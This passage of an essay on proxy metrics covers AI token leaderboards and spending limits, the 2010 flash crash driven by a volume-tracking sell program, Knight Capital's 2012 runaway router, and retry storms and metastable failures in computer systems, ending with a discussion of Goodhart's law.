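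The effect of a spending limit therefore depends largely on what happens when somebody reaches it. Shopify cuts off a person's access when their daily spending jumps suddenly, and restores it once they confirm that the spending was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and revealed faults in the company's systems. The consulting firm Accenture reportedly pays for $29 worth of Claude per person per month from central funds and charges anything more to a project, with authorisation, though it told Forbes that reports of a firm limit were incorrect. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, considers a basic allowance plus project money reasonable, and objects mainly that companies tend to introduce it only after urging everyone to use AI and then seeing the bill.

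Uber's experience also suggests that a company can control costs without using AI less. By late August its agents were handling 9.4 times as many requests a week as in February, while total AI spending had been stable since April. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of each session and showed engineers the running cost as they worked. Once a model had processed text, Uber also began storing it for an hour instead of five minutes, so that an engineer could return from a break without the company paying to process it all again. With the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by nearly 34 per cent from its April peak.

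These savings are real, but they are per request, and a request is a unit of workload. Uber also reported that agents now make more than 70 per cent of its submitted code changes. Neither figure measures useful features, which Macdonald had asked about.

### Looking for pioneers

The best argument for keeping some record of token use is that, as Conaway points out, the heaviest users may have developed unusually effective ways of working, and managers can ask them to teach their colleagues. A leaderboard can also get hesitant people to experiment with AI tools. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells an AI coding agent, called tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but thought companies had got carried away (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*).

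Rewards for a high rank attract people who only want the rank. Before anyone competes, the top of the list probably contains some pioneers and a few people whose agents have got stuck. Once there are badges and titles, it also contains people who automate pointless prompts, and no one can tell these groups apart by token count alone. Conaway reports that competition has led some developers to keep their best prompts to themselves, which defeats the purpose of finding them.

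Shopify seems to have avoided the worst of this because Thawar talks to the top spenders about what they are doing. Faking usage is risky for an engineer who may have to explain it to the head of engineering. Shopify also renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar learned more from looking at who used the most expensive tokens, because those people were often doing in-depth work. That measure would be just as easy to game if Shopify gave prizes for it, since anyone can choose an expensive model for a trivial task.

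Conaway concludes that the harm from leaderboards largely outweighs the benefit, and suggests looking at token use by team, application or type of task instead of by person. This would still show where people were using AI in interesting ways, and would put less pressure on each employee to look busy. Some pressure would remain, because teams can be ranked too, as they were on Uber's leaderboard.

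### Autumn 2026

The best-known leaderboards had gone by the autumn, but organisations were still using token counts to measure AI's impact. In LeadDev's survey for its *AI Impact Report 2026*, 58 per cent of respondents said their organisation did so. Only 19 per cent called the measure effective, and 57 per cent said it was ineffective at gauging real value. If these figures cover the same respondents, at least 15 per cent worked somewhere that used the measure and thought it ineffective.

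Companies were also still tightening their limits. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that in October Apple cut the AI allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day, still far more than most companies spend. Other companies had decided against cutting back. In *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), one executive says that token spending had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and that the company did not want people to stop.

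The heaviest spenders as a group did not cut back either. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses data from Ramp, a company that processes business spending, reports that the top 1 per cent of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October. In June, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) had put the figure at $7,500. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October. Engineering teams' spending had fallen from its summer peak, although their use of AI was still rising.

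Falling prices explain how both could happen, and they make the token count even harder to interpret. Total AI spending in the Ramp data rose 1.65 per cent in October, while the average price of a million tokens fell 21 per cent. If the two figures cover the same purchases, the number of tokens grew by nearly 30 per cent that month.

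## Trading volume taken for market liquidity: the flash crash of 2010

In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Trading volume, a count of the work done in the financial markets, rose steeply, and a computer program was using it to set the speed of its selling. Hardly anyone was trying to raise the volume, unlike the employees who knowingly ran pointless prompts to climb a leaderboard.

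### Volume and liquidity

A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The program sold E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors settle them in cash, so no shares change hands. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. An investor who owns shares and fears that prices will fall can sell E-Minis as a *hedge*, because a gain on the futures would then offset the loss on the shares.

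A market is *liquid* if people can buy or sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity is hard to measure directly. One partial measure is *depth*, the total of the buy or sell orders waiting on the exchange. Another is *volume*, the number of contracts traded in a given time. Volume is a natural proxy because a busy market usually has plenty of willing buyers. But a trade adds the same amount to volume whether the buyer keeps the contract for a month or half a second.

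*High-frequency traders* are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little at any time. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, and classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. On the three earlier days, these accounts made 34 per cent of the volume, or about 820,000 contracts a day. Yet as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly one for every 200 they traded in a day.

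### An order tied to volume

Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, thought the European debt crisis might spread to the United States. To protect its funds, it set out to sell 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), later investigated and reported that the firm's selling program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, with no regard to price or time. Their summary, which appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), does not name the firm, but the press did.

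CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explained that the rule of following volume would let the orders "dynamically adapt to market liquidity". The program would sell slowly when trading was slow, to avoid pushing the price down, and could sell more when trading was busy. This works as long as busy trading means that more people want to buy contracts and keep them.

Volume had averaged about 4,600 contracts a minute during the same minutes of the three previous days, according to the trade tables in slides by Kirilenko and colleagues. At that volume the program would have needed about three hours, but it finished in 20 minutes. Within the previous year the same firm had sold another 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using some manual trading and several algorithms that also factored in price and time.

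The market was already fragile when the program started because buy-side depth in the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. The program's sell order was about one and a half times as large as all the buy orders waiting on the exchange. A program that tracked depth could have slowed its selling in response.

### How the selling sped up

The program began at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time. Its first buyers probably included many high-frequency traders, who built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the program for the same buyers. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those three minutes, most of which they bought and then resold.

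The higher volume raised the program's quota, so it sold faster, though longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

With too few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Buy-side depth fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

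Roughly 55,000 contracts changed hands in those 14 seconds, about fifty times the usual rate. By the end, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts. The regulators concluded that in volatile periods "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity". Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, adds that the burst of resales made the program sell faster, which probably increased the program's temporary effect on the price.

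The trouble then spread to individual shares, where volume rose nearly tenfold. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices fell sharply. Some of these firms went back to trading by hand, but their traders could not keep up with the volume, so they traded only some of the shares. The extra volume thus directly reduced liquidity. In some shares the only remaining buy orders were *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that dealers post only to meet a duty to quote. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

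### A model of the loop

A simple equation shows how strong such a loop can become. It is made up for illustration and does not come from the regulators or any study of the crash.

Let B be the volume per minute that would exist without the program. Suppose traders resell each contract the program sells k times before somebody keeps it, so that each sale adds 1 + k contracts to the volume. If the total volume V settles at a steady level, the program sells 0.09V a minute, and

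V = B + 0.09(1 + k)V, which gives V = B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k)).

| Resales per contract (k) | Steady volume | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1B | 0.1B |
| 5 | 2.2B | 0.2B |
| 8 | 5.3B | 0.5B |
| 10 | 100B | 9B |

Suppose other trading produces 5,000 contracts a minute and k is 5. The program starts by selling 450 contracts, which produce 2,700 contracts of volume once traders have resold them. The total is now 7,700, so in the next minute the program sells 693. It eventually settles at about 980 a minute, more than twice its starting pace, although no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

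Volume rises most steeply near the end of the range. Going from no resales to five doubles it, while going from eight to ten multiplies it by 19. Above about 10.1 resales, volume has no steady level and would grow until the order ran out. Growth near that point takes time, however, and with k at 10, volume would reach only about 13 times B after 13 minutes.

The real loop was probably much weaker than that. The table below uses the trade data in the slides. *Fundamental* traders mainly buy or mainly sell over the day, and *opportunistic* traders move in and out of positions more slowly than high-frequency traders.

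| Contracts sold between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. | Average, 3–5 May | 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 23,746 | 152,436 |
| Other fast middlemen | 6,484 | 32,489 |
| Fundamental sellers | 8,428 | 94,101 |
| Fundamental buyers | 3,064 | 28,694 |
| Opportunistic traders | 20,049 | 189,790 |
| Small traders | 232 | 1,032 |
| All | 62,003 | 498,542 |

During the fall, about 5.3 contracts changed hands for every one that fundamental sellers sold, which suggests a k of a little over 4. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in this period. If traders resold these as often as the others, they account for about 185,000 of the 498,542 contracts traded. Without them, volume would still have been about five times its usual level, assuming everybody else had behaved the same way. High-frequency traders made 31 per cent of the sales, down from their usual 38, so their resales explain only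 part of the jump in volume. High-frequency traders dominated the market only in the last few seconds.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, called Stop Logic, halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It acts when a chain of waiting orders would move the price beyond a set limit. For the E-Mini, the limit was six index points, or a little over half a per cent. This trigger tracks liquidity much more closely than volume does, because it depends on how far the price would move.

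During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but nobody could buy or sell. This stopped the fast traders from passing contracts around and gave buyers time to come forward. Trading resumed with an auction, like the one that opens each trading day, which set a single starting price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the program started. The market recovered quickly compared with computer systems that stay overloaded after the original cause has gone.

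The five-second pause more likely worked by bringing back buyers than by reducing the trading volume that the program responded to. The program based its sales on a minute of volume, and the pause lasted only a twelfth of that. It then sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at nearly three times its average pace during the fall, while the price was rising. In their slides, Kirilenko and colleagues still list how the pause worked as an open question.

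The regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across all US markets. In September they extended the rule to the larger Russell 1000 index and some funds. They also set clearer rules for cancelling mistaken trades, because uncertainty about which trades would stand had made some firms reluctant to buy. SEC staff also planned to consider price bands, which would block trades outside set limits and let the rest continue. The US markets already had circuit breakers for a general fall, but the flash crash had not triggered them.

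These pauses respond to prices, so they can stop a fall whatever its cause, but they do not prevent anyone from tying an order's pace to trading volume.

### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that markets normally absorb such trades easily. CME Group also defended the order by citing the firm's small share of trading, which it put at less than 9 per cent of volume while the program was running and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

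Both defences measure the order against volume, which had stopped being a guide to how much the market could absorb. Fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought during the fall, and the program's 35,000 were about two fifths of that. Fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. A share below 5 per cent is also partly to be expected from a program that aims for 9 per cent of the *previous* minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, the program's sales are only 4.5 per cent of the new total.

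CME's other argument is harder to answer. The program sold more than half of the order while the market was rising, and at a faster pace than before, so its heavy selling was not enough to make prices fall when there were buyers.

Dave Cummings, who owned the high-speed trading firm Tradebot, called the order historic incompetence. In *Waddell Stupidity Caused Crash*, Cummings (2010) asked who would sell $4.1 billion of anything without setting a limit price. He had an obvious interest in blaming someone other than high-frequency traders, but a limit price would have stopped the program from selling at the bottom.

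Nanex, a market data company, came to nearly the opposite view after obtaining records of the trades. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* quotes Nanex's finding that Waddell's trades were "practically absent during the torrential sell-off". Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, blamed a trader who had bought 3,000 of Waddell's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the buy orders at ten successive price levels. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he thought the resulting surge of data had overwhelmed other firms' systems.

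Hunsader also disputed the description of the program. Flood reports in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the program belonged to the firm's broker, Barclays Capital, and that Hunsader thought it clearly did take price into account. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed both firms and was confident in its description.

Nanex also argued that the program always placed its sell orders above the market price and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it could not have pushed the price down by using up buy orders, although a growing number of sell orders might still have discouraged others from paying more. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a finding by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that half of the program's orders were *market orders*, which trade at once at the best available price.

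Part of this quarrel was about the meaning of liquidity. In 2012 Nanex exchanged emails with one of Kirilenko's co-authors, which kbit reposted in *Nanex ~ The SEC Redefines Liquidity (when it's convenient)*. Nanex said a trader provides liquidity by leaving an order on the exchange for others to use. The co-author meant being willing to take on contracts when others want to get rid of them, and agreed that the paper's terminology was confusing. By the co-author's standard, the high-frequency traders provided almost no liquidity in those last 14 seconds, since they kept only about 200 of 27,000 contracts.

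Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. The statistical relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was about the same during the fall as on the previous three days, whereas for slower middlemen it changed. The imbalance between sellers and buyers was far larger than any position the fast traders were ever willing to hold. They may still have made the fall worse, since they sold 2,000 contracts at a bad moment. But their consistent behaviour explains why volume had seemed a good guide to liquidity until then. On a normal day, someone else soon buys the contracts from the fast traders. On 6 May they traded in much the same way, but there was no one to buy the contracts from them.

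In April 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts his alleged profit at $40 million. According to CAIA's account of the prosecutors' theory, his program produced large sell orders that made heavy selling seem imminent, just as the Waddell order arrived. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in November 2016.

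Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the day's trading by the millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash, as Fortune (2016) reports. According to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed the state of the market together with a large sell order carried out in a particularly disruptive way. This conclusion broadly supports the regulators. The spoofing does show a problem with using depth instead of volume to measure liquidity, because anyone can add to depth with orders they mean to cancel.

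Menkveld and Yueshen suggest a further cause in their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*. Arbitrageurs normally connect the E-Mini with the market for shares, so a large seller in one can draw on buyers in the other. If that connection broke down, as their evidence suggests, the program had to rely on E-Mini buyers alone. E-Mini volume would not have shown this either.

Most of these objections do not refute the claim that volume was a poor measure of liquidity for the program to follow. Volume was far above normal when there were almost no buyers, whoever was to blame, and even CME described the 9 per cent rule as a way of adapting to liquidity. It is much less certain that the loop between volume and selling caused the crash. The loop probably made a fall already under way faster and deeper.

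This failure also differed from the token leaderboards because hardly anyone was rewarding volume. The program raised volume only as a side effect of using it as a measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure was mostly extremal, since volume had tracked liquidity well enough in ordinary conditions. Some stock exchanges reward trading more directly by paying rebates for orders that add liquidity. Joe Saluzzi, a stockbroker, told Euromoney that some firms trade back and forth mainly to collect these rebates, which "gives an illusion of a liquid market".

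### Knight Capital

The selling program at least stopped at 75,000, because it kept count of its sales. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a program that kept no such count, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes.

Knight used an automatic router to send its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The router split each "parent" order, for instance to buy a certain number of shares, into smaller "child" orders. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the router. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

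In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch on went to all eight servers. Seven processed them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, however many shares it had already traded.

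| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | |
|---|---|
| Customer orders affected | 212 |
| Completed trades | over 4 million |
| Shares traded | over 397 million |
| Time | about 45 minutes |
| Unwanted purchases (net) | about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted sales (net) | about $3.15 billion in 74 stocks |

On average, each customer order led to almost 19,000 trades. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

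Knight's staff suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old Power Peg code active on those servers too. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

In the flash crash, the program followed trading volume when it was not the sign of liquidity it usually is, whereas Knight's router had lost the only count that could have made it stop. Knight's error also made volume misleading for other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Any program trading a fixed share of volume in those stocks would have sped up because of the error.

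A rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have controls against mistaken and duplicate orders, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have shown that millions of orders were going out for the 212 that had come in.

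## Servers kept busy with useless work: retry storms

In a *retry storm*, programs repeat their requests to a slow server, and the repeats keep the server too busy to answer anything in time. This can happen even when every part does what its designers intended, unlike Knight Capital's runaway trades, which came from faulty software.

### Requests, queues and timeouts

When someone opens an app on their phone, the app (the *client*) sends requests to a *server*, a computer that does work for other programs. Requests that arrive while the server is busy wait in a *queue*. If the client gets no reply within a set time (the *timeout*), it usually sends the request again (a *retry*). Retries are useful because most faults are brief. If a message gets lost, the second attempt normally succeeds and the user notices nothing.

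The server often cannot detect that a client has given up. It takes the old request from the queue, does all the work and sends an answer that nobody is waiting for. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* how such work can use up a whole system's capacity. A short fault or a burst of traffic lengthens the queue until the wait exceeds the timeout, and from then on every answer comes too late. Brooker describes this state as "Up, but down": throughput is as high as ever, but goodput, the rate of useful work, is zero.

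Each late answer leads to a retry, so the load can stay above the server's capacity long after the burst is over. Without retries, the queue would start to shrink once traffic fell below that capacity.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

The early internet had the same problem. Computers on the internet split data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If no acknowledgement comes in time, the sender sends the packet again. When a long queue along the route delays a packet, the sender adds a second copy while the first is still on its way, which makes the queue longer.

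Nagle (1984) called this *congestion collapse* in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*. Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, whose private network had little spare capacity. The company's engineers deliberately pushed the network into collapse as an experiment and found that it did not recover. Every packet crossed the network several times, and throughput stayed at a small fraction of normal. The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, had mostly avoided congestion collapse because it had plenty of spare capacity.

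The internet had its first congestion collapse in October 1986, when it had about 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that data between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, 400 yards away, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At 40 bits per second, a page of 2,000 characters would take almost seven minutes to send instead of half a second.

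Jacobson also recorded a connection between two computers that used only 35 per cent of the available bandwidth productively and the rest to repeat data. The sender transmitted almost everything at least twice, and some data five times. Part of the problem was the recommended way of setting the timeout, which worked only when the network load was 30 per cent or less. Above that, delays varied so much that computers repeated packets that were merely late.

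Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels improved the sending computers' estimate of how long an acknowledgement should take. They added *exponential backoff*, which makes a sender wait longer before each repeated attempt, and *slow start*, which makes it begin with a single packet and send more as acknowledgements come back. A sender also halves its data in transit whenever a timeout suggests that a packet was lost. In a second recording under the same conditions, slow start eliminated the repeats and raised the useful rate from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second.

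*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) defines congestion collapse as occurring when an increase in load reduces the useful work a network does. This can happen even when no packets are resent. In a simulation the paper describes, three connections that slow down when packets go missing share a link with a stream that never slows down. The stream's packets must then cross a much narrower link, which discards most of them after they have already used capacity on the shared link.

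| Stream's sending rate | Stream's goodput | Goodput of the other three | Total goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Once the stream fills the narrow link, sending faster gets no more of its data through. It only takes capacity away from the others.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Engineers at internet companies later saw many collapses of this kind and gave them different names, such as "death spiral" and "cascading failure". *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) grouped them as *metastable failures*. In these failures, a *trigger*, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the system, and a *sustaining effect*, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) points out that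 in an ordinary overload the system recovers once the trigger has gone.

Bronson and colleagues regard the sustaining effect as the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same collapse. They also found that this effect often comes from a feature engineers added to make the system faster or more reliable.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache can answer 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The database's answers then time out, so the system cannot use them to refill the cache. Operators knowingly accept this vulnerability because enough spare capacity to be safe would cost far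 more.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures they judged metastable. One more from inside Twitter brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 publicly reported failures. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35 per cent of the incidents involved a spike in load. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted over three days.

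At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable. The survey doesn't show how common such failures are overall, because companies mainly publish reports on severe incidents. Many reports also lacked detail, and Huang and colleagues marked some of the 21 failures as only plausible cases.

During a test at peak load at Twitter, a growing queue used more memory, so the system spent more time clearing out unused data. This slowed the real work and made the queue grow further. The failure did not depend on retries. Even after engineers cut the load several times, the share of successful requests stayed below target until the service restarted.

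### A ten-minute surge

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a simple system to find out when it would collapse. One server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. Traffic rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The system recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it did not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation.

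The reason is easiest to see if requests arrive at even intervals. At the start of the surge, the queue grows by five requests a second, so after ten seconds it holds 50 and a new request has to wait five seconds. Requests that arrive after this point time out, and their retries start to reach the server 15 seconds into the surge. Before 20 seconds have passed, the queue reaches 150 and a new request has to wait 15 seconds, three times the client's timeout.

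When the surge ends, only five new clients arrive each second. But none of them gets an answer in time, so each makes six attempts, and the server receives 30 requests a second when it can handle 10. The queue stays full and every answer is late. In this simplified version, a 20-second surge would have been enough to cause the collapse.

If the queue holds at most 35 requests, none waits more than 3.5 seconds, so every request the server accepts gets a useful answer. The server refuses the others at once. During the surge it can serve only 10 of the 15 clients who arrive each second, so a third of them fail however often they retry. Once traffic falls back to 5 clients a second, the server has enough spare capacity to clear the remaining retries.

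| After the surge | Room for 150 | Room for 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait when the queue is full | 15 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Requests arriving per second | 30 | 5 |
| Throughput per second | 10 | 5 |
| Goodput per second | 0 | 5 |

The collapsed server completes twice as many requests as the healthy one. A manager who saw only the throughput would probably think the collapsed server was doing better.

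Real requests arrive irregularly and take varying amounts of time, so whether the system collapses depends partly on chance. Isaacs and colleagues built a mathematical model that uses the number of queued requests and the number of clients waiting to retry to predict which way the system is likely to move next. The tipping point is at about 40 queued requests and 30 clients waiting to retry. Below that point the queue tends to empty, and above it the system tends to get stuck.

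The researchers then reproduced the collapse on AWS infrastructure, using a dummy service that only slept for as long as a real one would have worked. The share of retries after the surge was 20 per cent higher than in the simulation, and they were still looking for the reason. By the time they presented the paper in May 2025, they had begun to apply the method to existing AWS services.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

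Five months later, AWS had a collapse of this kind in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trigger was a timing error between two automatic programs. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, the error erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

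One of the dependent services was DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM), which manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. DWFM holds a *lease* on each server and keeps it by completing a check every few minutes. These checks need the database, so while it was unreachable, they failed and the leases gradually expired. Customers' existing machines continued to run, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

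When the database came back, DWFM began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before DWFM could complete them, and it queued more work to try again. AWS says DWFM had entered "congestive collapse" and was "unable to make forward progress", although the database was now working.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several measures, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran DWFM. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish before they expired. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. DWFM took about three hours to recover from a database fault that had lasted a little over two and a half hours.

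The delayed work then overloaded the next system, Network Manager, which connects new virtual machines to the network. By 6:21 a.m. its backlog was causing delays, and new machines started without a working connection. Automatic health checks tested some of them too early and removed working equipment from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching added load to the health-check system and slowed it down. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m., and the last effects on new machines ended that afternoon.

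AWS's account doesn't include the number of lease attempts, so DWFM's throughput during the collapse is unknown. The attempts were clearly using up DWFM's time without producing enough leases for it to recover.

### What each remedy does to the loop

Limiting the queue's length keeps the wait shorter than the timeout. In the example of Isaacs and colleagues, the server handles 50 requests in the five seconds a client will wait, so the limit has to be somewhat below 50. But during a brief burst, a short queue turns away some requests that a longer one could have held.

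Nagle warned in 1984 that extra memory, which engineers often expect to help, would only delay a congestion collapse and make it worse when it came. A follow-up, *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985), considers switches that can store any number of packets. Internet packets have a limited lifetime, and under overload the queue grows until packets reach the front just before they expire. The switch discards those that are already too old and forwards the rest, which expire at the next switch. The first switch sends at full speed, but no packets reach their destination. Discarding expired work is therefore not enough if the server always works on whatever is about to expire.

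Retry limits reduce the amount of extra work that an overload can create. Huang and colleagues prove that a system will never have a metastable failure if

L < C / (w₁ × w₂),

where L is its normal load, C is its normal capacity, w₁ is the largest factor by which retries or other effects can multiply the load, and w₂ is the largest factor by which overload can divide the capacity. In the example, five retries make w₁ equal to 6, and w₂ is 1. The load is then certain to be safe only below 1.7 requests a second, well under the normal 5. With a single retry the threshold would be exactly 5. A *retry budget*, which limits retries to a share of all requests, does better still. If retries could never exceed 10 per cent of first attempts, the threshold would be about 9.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the system with the short queue recovers at a load of 5 despite its five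 retries.

Engineers can reduce the load directly by refusing some of the work (*load shedding*) or by limiting how fast it arrives (throttling). More than half of the incidents in the survey ended with a measure of this kind. According to Huang and colleagues, engineers who do not understand the loop have trouble judging how much to cut. Traffic has to fall below its normal level for a while. In the example, with the queue full and every client making six attempts, engineers would have to admit fewer than 1.7 new clients a second until the queue had shrunk, and could then let traffic return to 5.

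A restart empties the queue at once, which is partly why turning a system off and on again so often works, but the clients are still there. In the example, about 125 of them would retry and 25 new ones would arrive in the five seconds after the restart. The server could handle only 50 requests in that time, so the queue might well fill up again. This may be why AWS's engineers throttled the incoming work as well as restarting machines. The trading pause that halted the flash crash also interrupted a loop, although it left traders' orders in place.

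Brooker has reservations about some remedies. A system that changes its rules during overload is harder to reason about, because its engineers seldom see it behave that way. Giving priority to the most important work is sensible, but many systems have no clear order of importance, or the business does not want to choose which customers to turn away. AWS plans to add tests of DWFM's recovery, and to use queue length to limit the work entering the systems that distribute network settings.

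### The theory of metastable faults

Retries can sustain an overload, but an engineer also needs to know whether a particular system is at risk. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in how a system's parts interact. Each part, on its own, returns to normal after a shock. A server works through its queue, and a client retries until it has its answers. But what one part does to recover can push another further from normal.

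Each part of the system has a number that measures its distance from a good state. For the server, this could be the number of queued requests beyond what it can process in one step. The server's own work never increases this number, but the client's retries can. The client's number depends on how many of its requests are still waiting, and the server doesn't reduce that number while it is answering duplicates. A *metastable fault* is a loop of parts in which each can keep the next away from its good state or push it further away.

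Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure cannot happen without such a fault. Engineers could therefore rule out metastable failures by checking the parts in pairs and finding no closed chain. A system with a fault may still never fail, depending on the order in which its parts do their work.

In their model, a server can process 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, and clients retry every four steps. A late answer still counts, unlike in Brooker's account, but the system still collapses after a large enough surge because the queue fills with repeats of requests that the server has already answered. If the server keeps new requests in a separate queue and handles them first, clients get their answers and stop retrying. Exponential backoff also works, but it makes waits longer.

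On this view, load shedding treats the symptom. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also report a failure on a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, without the high delays and low goodput typical of a retry storm. Not all metastable failures, then, are runaway workloads.

The theory is still some way from practical use. The proof assumes that every part has a suitable measure of distance, and it is not yet known whether all self-correcting systems have one. Production systems have many thousands of lines of code, and the parts of a loop may be in different layers of software that no single engineer knows well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a modest first step.

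### Whether this is Goodhart's law

In John and colleagues' account, proxy failure requires somebody to reward or select by the proxy. Throughput does not meet this condition in a retry storm, where it rises as a side effect. Nobody rewarded DWFM for making more lease attempts, and no program in Isaacs and colleagues' example uses throughput to make a decision.

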